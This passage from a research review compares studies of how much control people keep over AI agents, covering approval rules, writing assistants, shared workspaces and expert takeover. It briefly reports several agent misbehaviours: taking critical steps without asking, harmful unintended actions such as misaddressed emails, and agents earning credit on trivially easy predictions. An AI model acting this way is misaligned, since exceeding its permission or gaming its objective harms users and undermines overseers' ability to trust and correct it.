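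The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than approving each action did (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review did (95% CI 3.2 to 25.8). Based on the number of unwanted actions that went through, people with rules appear to have blocked about 40%, which implies roughly 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for automated review. None of the three arrangements seriously interfered with the agent's intended work.

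People mostly used the rules to postpone their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then often approved the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran automatically. The rules reduced approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but having fewer requests did not make people more careful. Setting the rules also used up much of the time people saved.

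Yan compared three complete designs, so the result does not show which feature caused the difference. It also does not show that rules are inherently weak, because a firm "never" would have blocked an unwanted action without relying on the user's attention later. But it is a reason not to assume that more ways to express a preference bring more protection. People who approved or blocked every action themselves stopped only about six percentage points more of the unwanted activity than the AI reviewer did, a gap smaller than the margin of error in either of Yan's main comparisons.

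### Separating control from information and effort

None of these newer trials isolates the effect of control on the quality of the work. An agent that pauses for approval also has to show people what it is doing, and they spend time reading what it shows them. Kumar and colleagues' plan mode added clarifying questions, and Pista added explanations and suggestions about what to check. Several of Pista's users said that the suggestions it made before starting work had pointed out problems they would have missed. That help came from better information, and people might have benefited just as much even if they could have acted on it only at the end.

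A robotics experiment comes closer to separating the two. *SHRIMP* (2026) compared a robot that showed no plan, one that showed its plan, and one that also let people edit the plan. People felt more in control when they could edit the plan than when they saw no plan, though seeing the plan may account for part of the increase. Editing also increased the workload compared with only seeing the plan, although this difference was significant for just one task, cleaning a table. This second comparison is more useful here because people saw the plan in both cases. Both findings concern people's experience, not how well the robot did its job.

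Information can produce a similar gap between confidence and performance without any change in control. In the final experiment of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve people looked for errors in an agent's work using either its usual log or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, they found errors faster (*g* = −0.65 for time taken), but their accuracy barely improved (*g* = 0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). With so few people, all three figures are rough estimates. Still, if an experiment added new controls and a clearer display together, researchers could easily attribute confidence to the controls when it came from the display.

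People with extensive control over an agent can still fail to notice when they need to use it. An earlier experiment in the same paper used Magentic-UI, an agent whose users can edit the plan, take over the web browser and approve actions that are hard to reverse. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, adding a pizza to an online shopping basket, only one of nine attempts went wrong. The experiment didn't include a version with less control for comparison, so it can't show whether these controls helped, but they were not enough to prevent errors that people overlooked.

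A cleaner test of the bus report would give two groups of officials the same sources, figures and pauses. One group could change the work at each pause, while the other could only click to continue. If graders preferred one group's reports, the likely cause would be the power to make changes. A third group that saw nothing until the final draft would show how much the information improved the reports. The experimenters would also need to record how long each official spent, since extra time with the evidence could improve a report by itself.

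Coding agents are well suited to such a test because developers already choose how often the agent must ask for permission. Yet no published trial appears to have given developers the same coding agent with different numbers of approval points and then graded the code. Researchers have mostly asked developers what they want or built prototypes. For example, Shukla (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers for *Hedwig*. They were frustrated by having to decide how much freedom to give their agents, and their preferences changed over time. The resulting prototype uses a developer's edits, corrections and approvals to learn when to act alone. This could reduce unnecessary interruptions, but an agent that learns from careless approvals might stop asking about the actions that most need review.

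A larger survey suggests that developers want firm limits on an agent more than a constant role in its work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would make them willing to give coding agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers, and 59% asked for agents whose actions they could limit, observe or reverse. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they had approved code they did not fully understand. Both measures were self-reported, and inexperience could explain the correlation. It is still a reason for a trial of approval points to record whether developers understood what they approved, as well as how often the agent asked.

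## Experiments in writing and creative work

Developers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but no such test exists for a story, song or thank-you letter. Readers disagree about what is good, and a text with flawless grammar can still be dull. Researchers therefore rely on partial measures, such as error counts and graders' marks for relevance or style.

People also want creative work to be their own. Ownership is the maker's feeling that the work belongs to them, and authorship is their willingness to take public credit for it. Someone writing to thank their mother probably cares who chose the words, while a transport official may not care whether a table of bus prices feels like their own work. Meta-analyses don't measure ownership or authorship, so the small and uncertain pooled gain for creation tasks describes only the product.

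### Three levels of control

Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, examined 62 papers from 2015 to 2023 on AI systems for visual art, music, fiction, games, design and performance. They sorted the systems by how much control people had over the AI's contributions:

- **No control (28 papers).** People cannot change or remove what the AI adds. In one drawing program, both the person and the AI draw lines and neither can erase any.
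- **Limited control (16 papers).** People influence the result within limits set by the AI, for example by choosing one of five ways to continue a story.
- **Full control (18 papers).** People can change or remove anything the AI adds. Users of one songwriting system can accept, edit or reject its lyrics and melodies.

Singh and colleagues conclude that high control brings more satisfaction, trust and ownership. Much of their evidence is what users said about particular systems. For example, in a study of a program for collecting images on a mood board, 8 of the 16 participants said they liked being left to make the decisions. The systems also differed in many ways besides control. The conclusion is about how people felt, and doesn't compare what they made. Some users were willing to give up some of a tool's expressive range for more control over its output, which might make the work worse.

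Many of the systems in the lowest category were for improvisation, where having no control is sometimes part of the activity. An improvising dancer, for example, can't go back and change a partner's last step.

Most writing assistants count as full control on this scale, because the writer can delete any sentence. The scale therefore can't distinguish an assistant that offers three words from one that offers a whole page. It also doesn't account for how the assistant is presented. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) built three writing assistants with identical functions and presented them as an agent, a tool or a kind of magic. They interviewed 18 writers, each of whom had used one version. The writers distinguished ownership of the style, of the ideas and of the effort, and the agent version drew more attention to the ideas that came from the AI. The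 interviews were exploratory, but they suggest that presentation can affect whose work people think it is, even when their control stays the same.

### More text from the AI

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how much text an assistant should offer. Each of the 131 participants responded to argumentative writing prompts without AI, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph, in varying order.

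Dhillon and colleagues found that sentence suggestions from an AI did not significantly improve writing quality or speed. Paragraph suggestions improved both, especially for people who did not write regularly or were less used to technology. But people felt moderately less ownership and satisfaction with AI help. The researchers suggest that single sentences interrupted writers and gave them little to work with, while a paragraph provided a structure they could adapt.

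People wrote better with paragraph suggestions than alone, which shows augmentation. The experiment can't show synergy, because none of its three conditions had the AI write the essay alone. The productivity gain is hard to interpret because the word count may have included text from the model, in which case accepting one long suggestion would raise it.

The experiment varied automation more than user control. People could adapt or ignore suggestions of either length, but the AI did more of the writing when it offered paragraphs. Today's models are also much stronger than the models of the time and would probably write better paragraphs, which could increase the gain in quality and give writers even less reason to use their own words. As Carrera and colleagues note, earlier research with an assistant called CoAuthor found that people who wrote less of a text felt less ownership of it.

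The output of a music model can seem random to its users, which makes it hard to steer towards what they want to express. *AI Song Contest* (2020) cites earlier work by Louie and colleagues on tools for steering such a model. They found that controls with a clear meaning, which might include a slider from sad to happy, significantly increased people's sense of agency and authorship. To find out whether the controls also improved the music, researchers would need to play listeners pieces made with and without them, and not reveal which were which.

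### Knowing how the assistant works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use their control better when they understand the system. They gave everyone the same controls and varied what participants knew about the system. The 48 participants, who had little experience with AI writing tools, each wrote a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer service job. They had 15 minutes, plus 5 more if they asked.

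Participants used a modified version of CoAuthor. Pressing the Tab key brought up to five ways to continue the text, which they could insert, edit or ignore. They could also type instructions in a box to steer the suggestions. The researchers set up the assistant to put one spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions.

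| | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Share of the letter typed by the writer | 61% | 58% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 15% | 23% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Relevance to the job (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Flow and clarity (out of 5) | 4.04 | 3.96 |
| Tone and style (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.04 |
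| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| Ownership (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.93 |

People who had learned how the assistant worked found it easier to use but left more errors in their letters. The grammar checker Grammarly suggested 1.6 corrections per 100 words for the group taught only how to use the assistant, and significantly more for the other group, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Two of the researchers graded the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no significant differences between the groups.

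Both groups exercised some oversight. About 40% of the suggestions were faulty, so people choosing at random would have accepted far more errors than either group did. All participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and some said they avoided faulty suggestions or corrected them after inserting them.

Both groups rated their control highly, and their ratings did not differ significantly on any question about control. In interviews, people said they felt in control because they could decide when to ask for suggestions, reject them and edit the text. They did have this control, but their sense of it did not predict how many mistakes they would leave in. The group with more errors did not rate the grammar of its letters any lower than the other group did.

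Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much. (A later section describes deference to AI among expert analysts.) They also suggest that these participants may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its grammar. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, and there are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

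- Native English speakers made up 67% of the group taught only how to use the assistant, but 42% of the other group. After allowing for native language, neither measure of accepted errors differed significantly between the groups.
- The difference in ease of use did not meet the stricter threshold that the researchers set because they were testing five ratings.
- A pilot with eight people pointed the other way. Errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people taught only how to use the assistant, and in 11% of those accepted by people who also learned how it worked.

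It is therefore too early to conclude that explaining an AI system makes people careless. But there was no sign in the main experiment that the explanation improved participants' letters. An organisation that relied on ratings of ease or control would not have noticed the extra errors.

### Whether control and ownership move together

Three studies from 2026 show that control, perceived control and ownership often do not rise together, so researchers cannot reliably measure one and infer the others.

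Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, deliberately made a chatbot harder to use. Their 24 participants wrote eight short answers of 50 to 80 words: one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and six with chatbots that each added a different obstacle. Participants' sense of ownership over their answers averaged 2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot and was higher in every other condition.

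| Condition | Increase in ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.71 |
| The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 |
| The prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Each reply is one sentence long | 1.38 |
| The reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time, and the user can't copy it | 1.21 |
| The user must draft an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
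| The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |

Most of these obstacles reduced people's control over the chatbot, for example by preventing them from copying a reply or getting a direct answer. Participants still felt more ownership, apparently because they did more of the work. When Chen and Gero asked what ownership meant, 17 of the 24 participants mentioned the human share of the work, while only 5 mentioned steering or shaping the output. The interviews covered control, but participants did not rate it after each task, so the study can't show how perceived control changed.

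All six obstacles increased the workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot, which people used for about three minutes per answer. They also took longer on average than writing without AI. Some people worked around them, including one who padded a prompt with strings of repeated letters. Nobody graded the answers, but people rated their own performance about the same with each obstacle as with the ordinary chatbot. For a text this short, anyone who mainly wanted ownership would have done better to write it alone.

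Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, studied a task in which the writer's own words matter more. They asked 401 people to write either a thank-you letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. One version of their AI asked questions when the writer paused but left the wording to the writer, while the other offered to complete the writer's sentences.

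Perceived control did not differ significantly between the two versions. People who had received questions claimed more ownership when they used a slider to divide it between themselves and the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they felt the text was their own. Letter writers felt more in control than people writing reflections, even though both had the same AI features.

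Among people offered completions, those who accepted a larger share reported less ownership on the slider (correlation −0.43) and less control (−0.24), but rated the experience more highly (0.22). Accepting the AI's words may weaken the sense of ownership, but people who care less about a text may also accept more suggestions. Reported technical problems also weaken the comparison between versions. Of the people meant to receive questions, 16% said the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of those offered completions.

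Bui and colleagues had an AI model score how much people revealed about themselves, but they did not measure the quality of the writing. The scores did not differ significantly between the versions. The exercise was meant to improve people's well-being, and even in this personal task, positive feelings rose more with completions, the version people credited with more of the ownership, than with questions.

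In the third study, people had more control before the AI produced anything. For *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) built a program that shows its interpretation of a request before it makes an image, story or video. A request for a picture of a cat's party, for example, might produce a diagram that includes a patio the user never mentioned. Users can edit the diagram, answer questions about what they want and change settings such as lighting or pace.

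Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the program for half an hour. They rated its effect on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant an increase. Control averaged 3.89, ownership 3.22 and authorship 2.75. Six of the eight felt more in control than with their usual AI tools, but only three of the seven who compared authorship felt a stronger sense of it. Half the participants reported high ownership. One of the others said that after choosing from the program's options at every step, they no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted.

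The study had no comparison group, and people compared the program with other tools from memory, so these figures are only suggestive. Wang and Pushkarna also report no measure of how good the images, stories and videos were. One designer said the questions revealed things they had not thought through, and early control could plausibly improve the work in this way.

The survey in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why someone can have many choices and still not feel that the result is theirs. People described one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. They tended to disown work if they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt ownership when they had led the work, even if they lacked the skill to do it alone. For example, some writers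 felt strong ownership of illustrated books that they could not have drawn. For the task that felt like their own, 42% said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task that did not.

The researchers recruited through their professional networks and got 64 usable responses, mostly from heavy AI users, so the percentages may not apply to other people. But the pattern suggests that people's sense of ownership depends more on taking the initiative than on how many controls they have. An official who approves forty steps of a bus report may feel less ownership than one who sets its argument and leaves the rest to the agent.

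### Better for the writer or better for the reader

Of these experiments, only those by Dhillon and colleagues and by Rismani and colleagues graded the finished text. Dhillon and colleagues found that having the AI write more improved quality, but writers' sense of ownership fell. In the cover letter experiment, the group that found the assistant easier to use made more mistakes. The other studies found gains in ownership or perceived control, but whether the work itself improved is unknown.

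How much this conflict between quality and ownership matters depends on who the work is for. Someone writing a private reflection can reasonably prefer their own clumsy sentences to an AI's polished ones, because nobody else has to read them. A council has no such reason to accept a worse bus report just so the official who writes it feels more ownership.

The council does have a reason to care whether the official understands the report. Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents felt little responsibility for work they did not understand, such as computer code they might later have to repair. Chen and Gero also tested how much people could recall of their own answers, scored from 0 to 1. The average was 0.88 for answers written without AI and 0.38 for those written with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot that replied only with questions raised the score by 0.40, more than any other obstacle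 did, but added about three minutes to each answer. An official who has to defend a report in public might find the extra time worthwhile. A blind comparison of the answers would show whether it also made them better to read.

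## Collaborative agents compared with autonomous agents

An autonomous agent takes one request and works on its own until it returns a result. A collaborative agent can also exchange messages with a person and share a workspace with them while it works. For the bus report, the official could send a question and collect a finished draft, or could watch the draft as the agent writes it, make edits and answer the agent's questions. If the joint report is better, the official's involvement probably helped, but it would take more evidence to show that their control was the reason.

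### A workspace that both can edit

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents software for comparing the two kinds of agent on three tasks: planning a trip, analysing tables of data, and writing the section of a research paper that describes earlier studies. The person and the agent share a document that either can edit at any time. For data analysis, they also share a notebook in which both can run code. Some work stays private, such as each side's searches when planning a trip.

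The person and the collaborative agent don't have to take turns, as they would with most chatbots. Either can send several messages in a row or keep editing while the other is busy. The agent can't watch the screen, so the software notifies it when the shared document changes, when a message arrives, and when neither side has acted for a while. In the best-performing version, the agent then decides whether to work on the task, send a message or wait. The autonomous agent has the same tools but can't send messages or wait.

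This arrangement gives users a good deal of control, because they can tell the agent what to do, edit its work and decide when to finish. Shao and colleagues separately measure who takes the initiative. A language model checks whether each message directs the work or tries to establish something that both sides need to know. Telling the agent to find a business-class flight counts as taking the initiative, while answering its question about dates does not. If one side sends a share *p* of the messages that count, then:

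initiative entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The score is 1 when both sides take the initiative equally often and 0 when one side takes all of it. Suppose the official sends 70% of the messages that count toward the score and the agent sends 30%. Since −log₂ 0.7 is about 0.51 and −log₂ 0.3 is about 1.74, the score is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or about 0.88.

The score would also be 0.88 if the agent sent the 70%, so it does not show who led. It excludes edits to the document, and the language model's labels agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels. The score also does not measure control. In one session that Shao and colleagues reproduce, the agent asked all the questions and the user only answered them, which gives a score of 0, but the user could still have rewritten the analysis or ended the session at any point.

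### What users preferred

In the main study, 99 people with relevant experience or a real need for the work completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Their collaborative agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Afterwards, they compared the joint result with one the autonomous agent had produced from their first request.

| | Trip planning | Data analysis | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|
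| Joint result preferred to the autonomous agent's | 86% | 74% | 66% |
| 95% confidence interval | 76% to 96% | 62% to 86% | 53% to 79% |
| Share of users' actions taken directly in the workspace | 24% | 21% | 32% |
| Initiative entropy | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (out of 5) | 3.78 | 4.06 | 3.06 |

Users could work entirely through messages, but they took between 21% and 32% of their actions directly in the workspace, for example by editing the draft. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that people value direct control. It may also be a sign that the collaboration was going badly, since people writing a related-work section acted directly most often, were the least satisfied, and preferred the joint result by the smallest margin. Many of them were experts with firm ideas about how to organise the papers, and they had to give the agent step-by-step instructions.

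The agent was often a poor partner. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions and poor awareness of the situation in 40%. In 18%, the agent took a critical step without asking first. Every session still produced a result, which the researchers attribute to people making sure the work got done.

A smaller experiment varied when users could step in. Twenty professional travel planners and data analysts first used a version in which they took turns with the agent and could do nothing during its turn, then used the ordinary version, which had the same agent but no turns. In both trip planning and data analysis, 70% preferred the ordinary version. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for trip planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis, but users' ratings of the finished work rose by only 0.03 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

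This comes closer to testing control than the main study does, because the agent stayed the same and users could now intervene at any moment. However, everyone used the turn-based version first, so practice could explain the improvement. Removing the turns also let the user and the agent work simultaneously, which would save time even if the user never corrected anything.

### Information, involvement or control

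Win rates of 66% to 86% seem to be good evidence that people should stay involved, but they are weaker evidence for human control because the joint sessions differed from the autonomous ones in several other ways.

The most important difference is that a collaborative agent can get more information from the user during the task. One user asked for a week in London and mentioned only later that the flight should have a business-class seat that folds flat. An autonomous agent working from the original request could not have known this. A questionnaire could have collected the same preference in advance without letting the user edit or redirect the plan, so any advantage of the collaborative agent may come from the extra information rather than from the user's control. The plan-editing experiment in an earlier section avoided this problem because every group's agent started from the same task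 description.

In Shao and colleagues' simulated experiments, GPT-4o played the user and received facts that the agent could learn only by communicating with it. In trip planning, these included budget limits and special requests about accommodation, and part of the score depended on meeting them. The autonomous agent therefore lost marks for failing to meet requirements it hadn't been told about.

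Even with this advantage, the best type of collaborative agent finished fewer tasks than the autonomous agent in nine of the twelve combinations of language model and task. The researchers tested four models on the three tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. Agents ignored messages, repeated themselves or left out steps. The published quality scores cover only finished tasks, so the next table adds a recalculation in which an unfinished task scores zero. The table shows results for GPT-4o, the model used in the study with real people.

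| | Tasks finished: alone | Tasks finished: with simulated user | Score of finished work: alone | Score of finished work: with simulated user | Score with unfinished work as zero: alone | Score with unfinished work as zero: with simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 87% | 74% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Data analysis | 99% | 89% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Related work | 96% | 97% | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

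On this stricter measure, which scores unfinished tasks as zero, collaboration clearly helped only with the related-work sections. The measure is harsh if people can ask the agent to continue, as the real users did, but it is the right one for a department with a fixed deadline.

The judges also differed. The real users compared the autonomous agent's work with something they had helped to make, and no outside reader graded the two blind. Their preferences may therefore partly reflect pride in their own work. General ratings may be even less informative than direct comparisons. In *Kolab* (2026), a study of professionals working with agents on long tasks, people's ratings of the collaboration and its results clustered so strongly at 5 that they were little help in judging which work was better.

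The joint results had also gone through more rounds of revision, so an autonomous agent might have closed part of the gap if told to check and improve its draft.

A better test would give the autonomous agent a written list of everything the user revealed during the joint session, and the same number of steps as the collaborative agent. Outside graders would then compare the results blind. If the joint work was still better, the improvement probably came from the user's corrections and choices. If the two were equally good, most of the benefit of collaboration came from the extra information the user gave the agent.

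*HAS-Bench* (2026) offers a partial comparison. It tested GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks with increasing amounts of human agency, and the agent had the specification or research goal from the start. Average results improved as people's role grew, but the gains differed between coding and research and could shrink at higher levels of human agency. Some individual tasks did not benefit. The paper suggests that when and how people are involved matters more than simply giving them a larger role.

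### When the agent leads

In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides when the person should contribute. It breaks the task into parts and calls on the person much as it would call on a piece of software, which reverses Shneiderman's tool metaphor. It does so when it needs judgement or creativity, information that only the person has, or permission.

Half of the experiment's 32 participants planned trips and half outlined stories. Each used the agent-led system for one task and an ordinary user-led chat for a similar one. Both ran on GPT-4o. Trip plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the agent led and 72.7% when the user did. An AI grader gave the agent-led stories 68.4 points and the user-led stories 58.6. Twenty independent raters preferred the agent-led story in 61% of comparisons and the user-led story in 37%. Story writers also reported less mental effort when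 the agent led.

People thus produced better work while taking less of the initiative. Because outside raters judged the work, this is stronger evidence about quality than the preferences of Shao and colleagues' users. But the agent did not only lead the chat. It also guided participants step by step, encouraged them, and chose its questions using a questionnaire they had filled in about their knowledge, preferences and limits. Any of these features could have helped in a chat that the user led. Some participants felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where people can take more control. The experiment had no autonomous agent for comparison, so it can't show whether the people improved on what GPT-4o would have done alone.

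An agent that leads also has to recognise when it needs help. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested this with tasks in professional software. In one arrangement, an expert watched the agent and could take over the computer at any time. In another, the expert stepped in only when the agent asked. The next table gives the share of harder tasks each model completed in VS Code, a code editor.

| Model | Alone | Expert helps when asked | Expert can take over |
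|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Relying on an agent to ask for help is of little use when the agent does not detect that it is in difficulty. The agents rarely asked for help. GPT-5 did so 0.3 times per task on average, whereas experts chose to take over 2.9 times. On the easier tasks, neither model asked for help, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them alone and Qwen2.5-VL failed 61%. With an expert who could take over, both models completed every easier task.

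Still, the experts may have done much of the work themselves. On each harder task, they spent an average of 48 seconds operating the computer when working with GPT-5 and 62 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL, not counting the time they spent watching the agent. Across all the software in the benchmark, experts needed an average of 83 seconds to do a task of this level from start to finish. The sample may also be very small, since all the percentages in the table fit a set of only 15 tasks. The experiment shows that an expert can rescue a failing agent, but not that the two together do better than the expert alone.

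Newer models may be better at judging when to involve a person. In the maze experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, only GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+, all from 2026, involved the person selectively. Teams with GPT 5.6 Sol or Qwen 3.8 finished every maze.

Command R, the much weaker fourth model, gave people most of the moves whether or not they were closer to the target. Its teams finished 45% of the mazes when the person began closer and no more than 23% otherwise. The model decided who moved on every turn, so a player who could see the way out had to wait until the model gave them a turn. The power to take over would probably have helped people a lot with a partner like this, but with GPT 5.6 Sol it could at most have saved a few moves.

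### More collaborators and approval gates

Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, found that adding collaborators can make the result worse. A transport department might ask both an economist and an engineer to work with the agent on a report, hoping that each would catch errors the other missed, and get a worse report than if it had asked only one of them.

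One study ran 1,482 simulated sessions in Collaborative Gym, using 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 played every role. Alone, it scored 0.71 out of 1. With a simulated data analyst it scored 0.69, with a simulated researcher 0.68, and with both 0.63. The three-member teams exchanged more messages than the pairs, but useful suggestions were often left out of the final answer.

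One task was to find the century in which copper first peaked. The simulated analyst, who could comment on the work but not stop it, asked for broader evidence and a check that the answer matched the question. The agent carried on with an unsuitable method and answered the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th.

Kotalwar and colleagues then had the team write a shared record, before starting, of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. The team also chose which actions needed approval and from whom, and the software blocked those actions until the chosen member agreed. With these additions, the three-member teams scored 0.76. The scores have standard errors of 0.05 to 0.06, so this is a fairly convincing gain over 0.63 but not over the 0.71 the model achieved alone.

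The power to block an action did little by itself. Three-member teams scored 0.64 when they had approval gates but no shared record, and 0.69 when they had the record but no gates. The department might get little from giving both the economist and the engineer a veto unless they first agree who checks the costs and who checks the battery range. Coordination also takes time, and adding both the gates and the record raised the number of messages in a three-member session from about 6 to 18.

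These sessions also give a reason not to treat evenly shared initiative as a goal. In the pairs with a simulated researcher, the shared record raised initiative entropy from 0.37 to 0.69, while the score fell from 0.68 to 0.64. That drop is too small to be reliable, but there is no sign that a more equal partnership produced better answers.

Because one model played everyone, the collaborators had different instructions but no experience or private knowledge of their own. The simulation therefore included the effort of coordinating people but left out much of the reason for involving them. Simulated colleagues may also judge work differently from real ones. In *Kolab*, no model predicted professionals' ratings more accurately than a rule that always guessed the most common rating. For output quality, GPT-6's predictions correlated most strongly with people's ratings, at only 0.35.

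When approval is burdensome, fewer, better-placed checks may work better than constant ones. Kotalwar and colleagues cite a test of AutoResearchClaw, an automated research system, in which targeted intervention did better than step-by-step oversight. For the bus report, this would mean asking the official to approve the criteria and cost assumptions, but running the searches without approval.

### Whether the advantage is shrinking

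GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now well behind the best models, and agents working alone have improved quickly. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, 2026) reports that in March 2024 GPT-4 completed 43% of a set of office tasks, and that on 26% of them it did some unintended harm, for example by sending an email to the wrong recipient. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% and did such harm on 2.5%. Freelance projects remain much harder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that the share of projects an agent could do at least as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% when the test first appeared to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5.

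Improvements that make agents better on their own could also raise the quality of joint work, so they do not necessarily make people less useful. To test this, researchers need to score agents alone and people working with agents on the same tasks. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers one such comparison, using 100 office tasks that involve finding and combining information from large, untidy collections of files. Twenty experts who could use agents met 80.7% of the grading criteria, while the best agent alone, which used the model GLM-5.1, met about 60%. The agents' average fell from 51% on easy tasks to 36% on hard ones, but the experts' score did not drop similarly.

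The size of that gap depends on which agents are in the comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Workspace Tasks with Large-Scale File Dependencies* (2026), included Claude Opus 4.7 and reported a best autonomous score of 68.7%, which reduces the gap from about 21 percentage points to 12. Neither gap measures how much the collaboration added, because no experts did the tasks without agents. Experts working alone might have scored close to 80.7%.

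Evidence from the second half of 2026 is thin. The maze experiment measured recent models both alone and with people, but nobody appears to have used such models to repeat Shao and colleagues' study of real work. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments to improve another AI model. After an expert suggested a direction, the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition reached 26.67% within two hours, while a run without guidance stayed at 23.33% for its full twelve hours. The difference is one more correct answer out of 30, and it comes from a single pair of runs.

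*MLE Agents* (2026) shows more clearly what people still contribute, though it includes no comparison. Its agents continually design and test changes to a large recommendation system, and engineers steer them by adding notes that take effect in the next round, without pausing the work. When an early version failed eight times in a row at the same kind of change, the engineers told it to try something else. They also found that the agents were earning credit for trivially easy click predictions, and corrected the objective. A more capable agent might have abandoned the failing approach unprompted, but it would be less able to determine what the company wanted the system to do well.

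To show that human involvement is losing its advantage, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with successive models, testing each model both alone and with similar users. The autonomous agent would need all the information that people could reasonably write down in advance, and graders should not know whether a person had helped with the work they were scoring. If the gap between joint and autonomous scores shrank with newer models, that would be evidence that the advantage is declining.

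The size of that gap depends partly on how often the agent fails on its own. In *ProSoftArena*, expert takeover added 60 percentage points to Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on the harder tasks and 47 to GPT-5's, but in both cases it removed about 64% of the failures. The gain was smaller for GPT-5 because it had fewer failures to fix. On tasks where an agent already succeeds 89% of the time, no partner can add more than 11 points. Researchers should therefore also report what share of the agent's failures people fix and how much correct work they spoil, which are the *d* and *f* of the break-even model.

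The amount of human work matters too. In a case study of alloy research, *MatHarness* (2026) separates corrections that people make once from those they have to make in every run. For example, when someone showed the agent how to avoid crashing a shared computer, it could store and reuse the instruction. Only the recurring corrections measure how much the agent still depends on people. The transport official may have to explain just once where to find reliable depot figures, but the choice between quieter and cheaper buses could come up in every report. A fall in recurring corrections would suggest that the agent needs less help if the reports stay as good, but if they get worse, the official may have stopped checking them.

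## Whether people use the control they have

User control improves a report only if the user notices something worth changing and changes it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial testing the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The researchers found that people could keep control over every decision and still let the agent make most of them.

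### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour working with a coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service, and farms chose whether to join. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%.

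The analysis involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield relative to operating costs | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare how productivity changed over time |
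| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| Weighting | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

An adviser who helps farms spend less on fertiliser may improve yield relative to costs without changing yield per hectare. The better measure depends on what the cooperative wants from the service.

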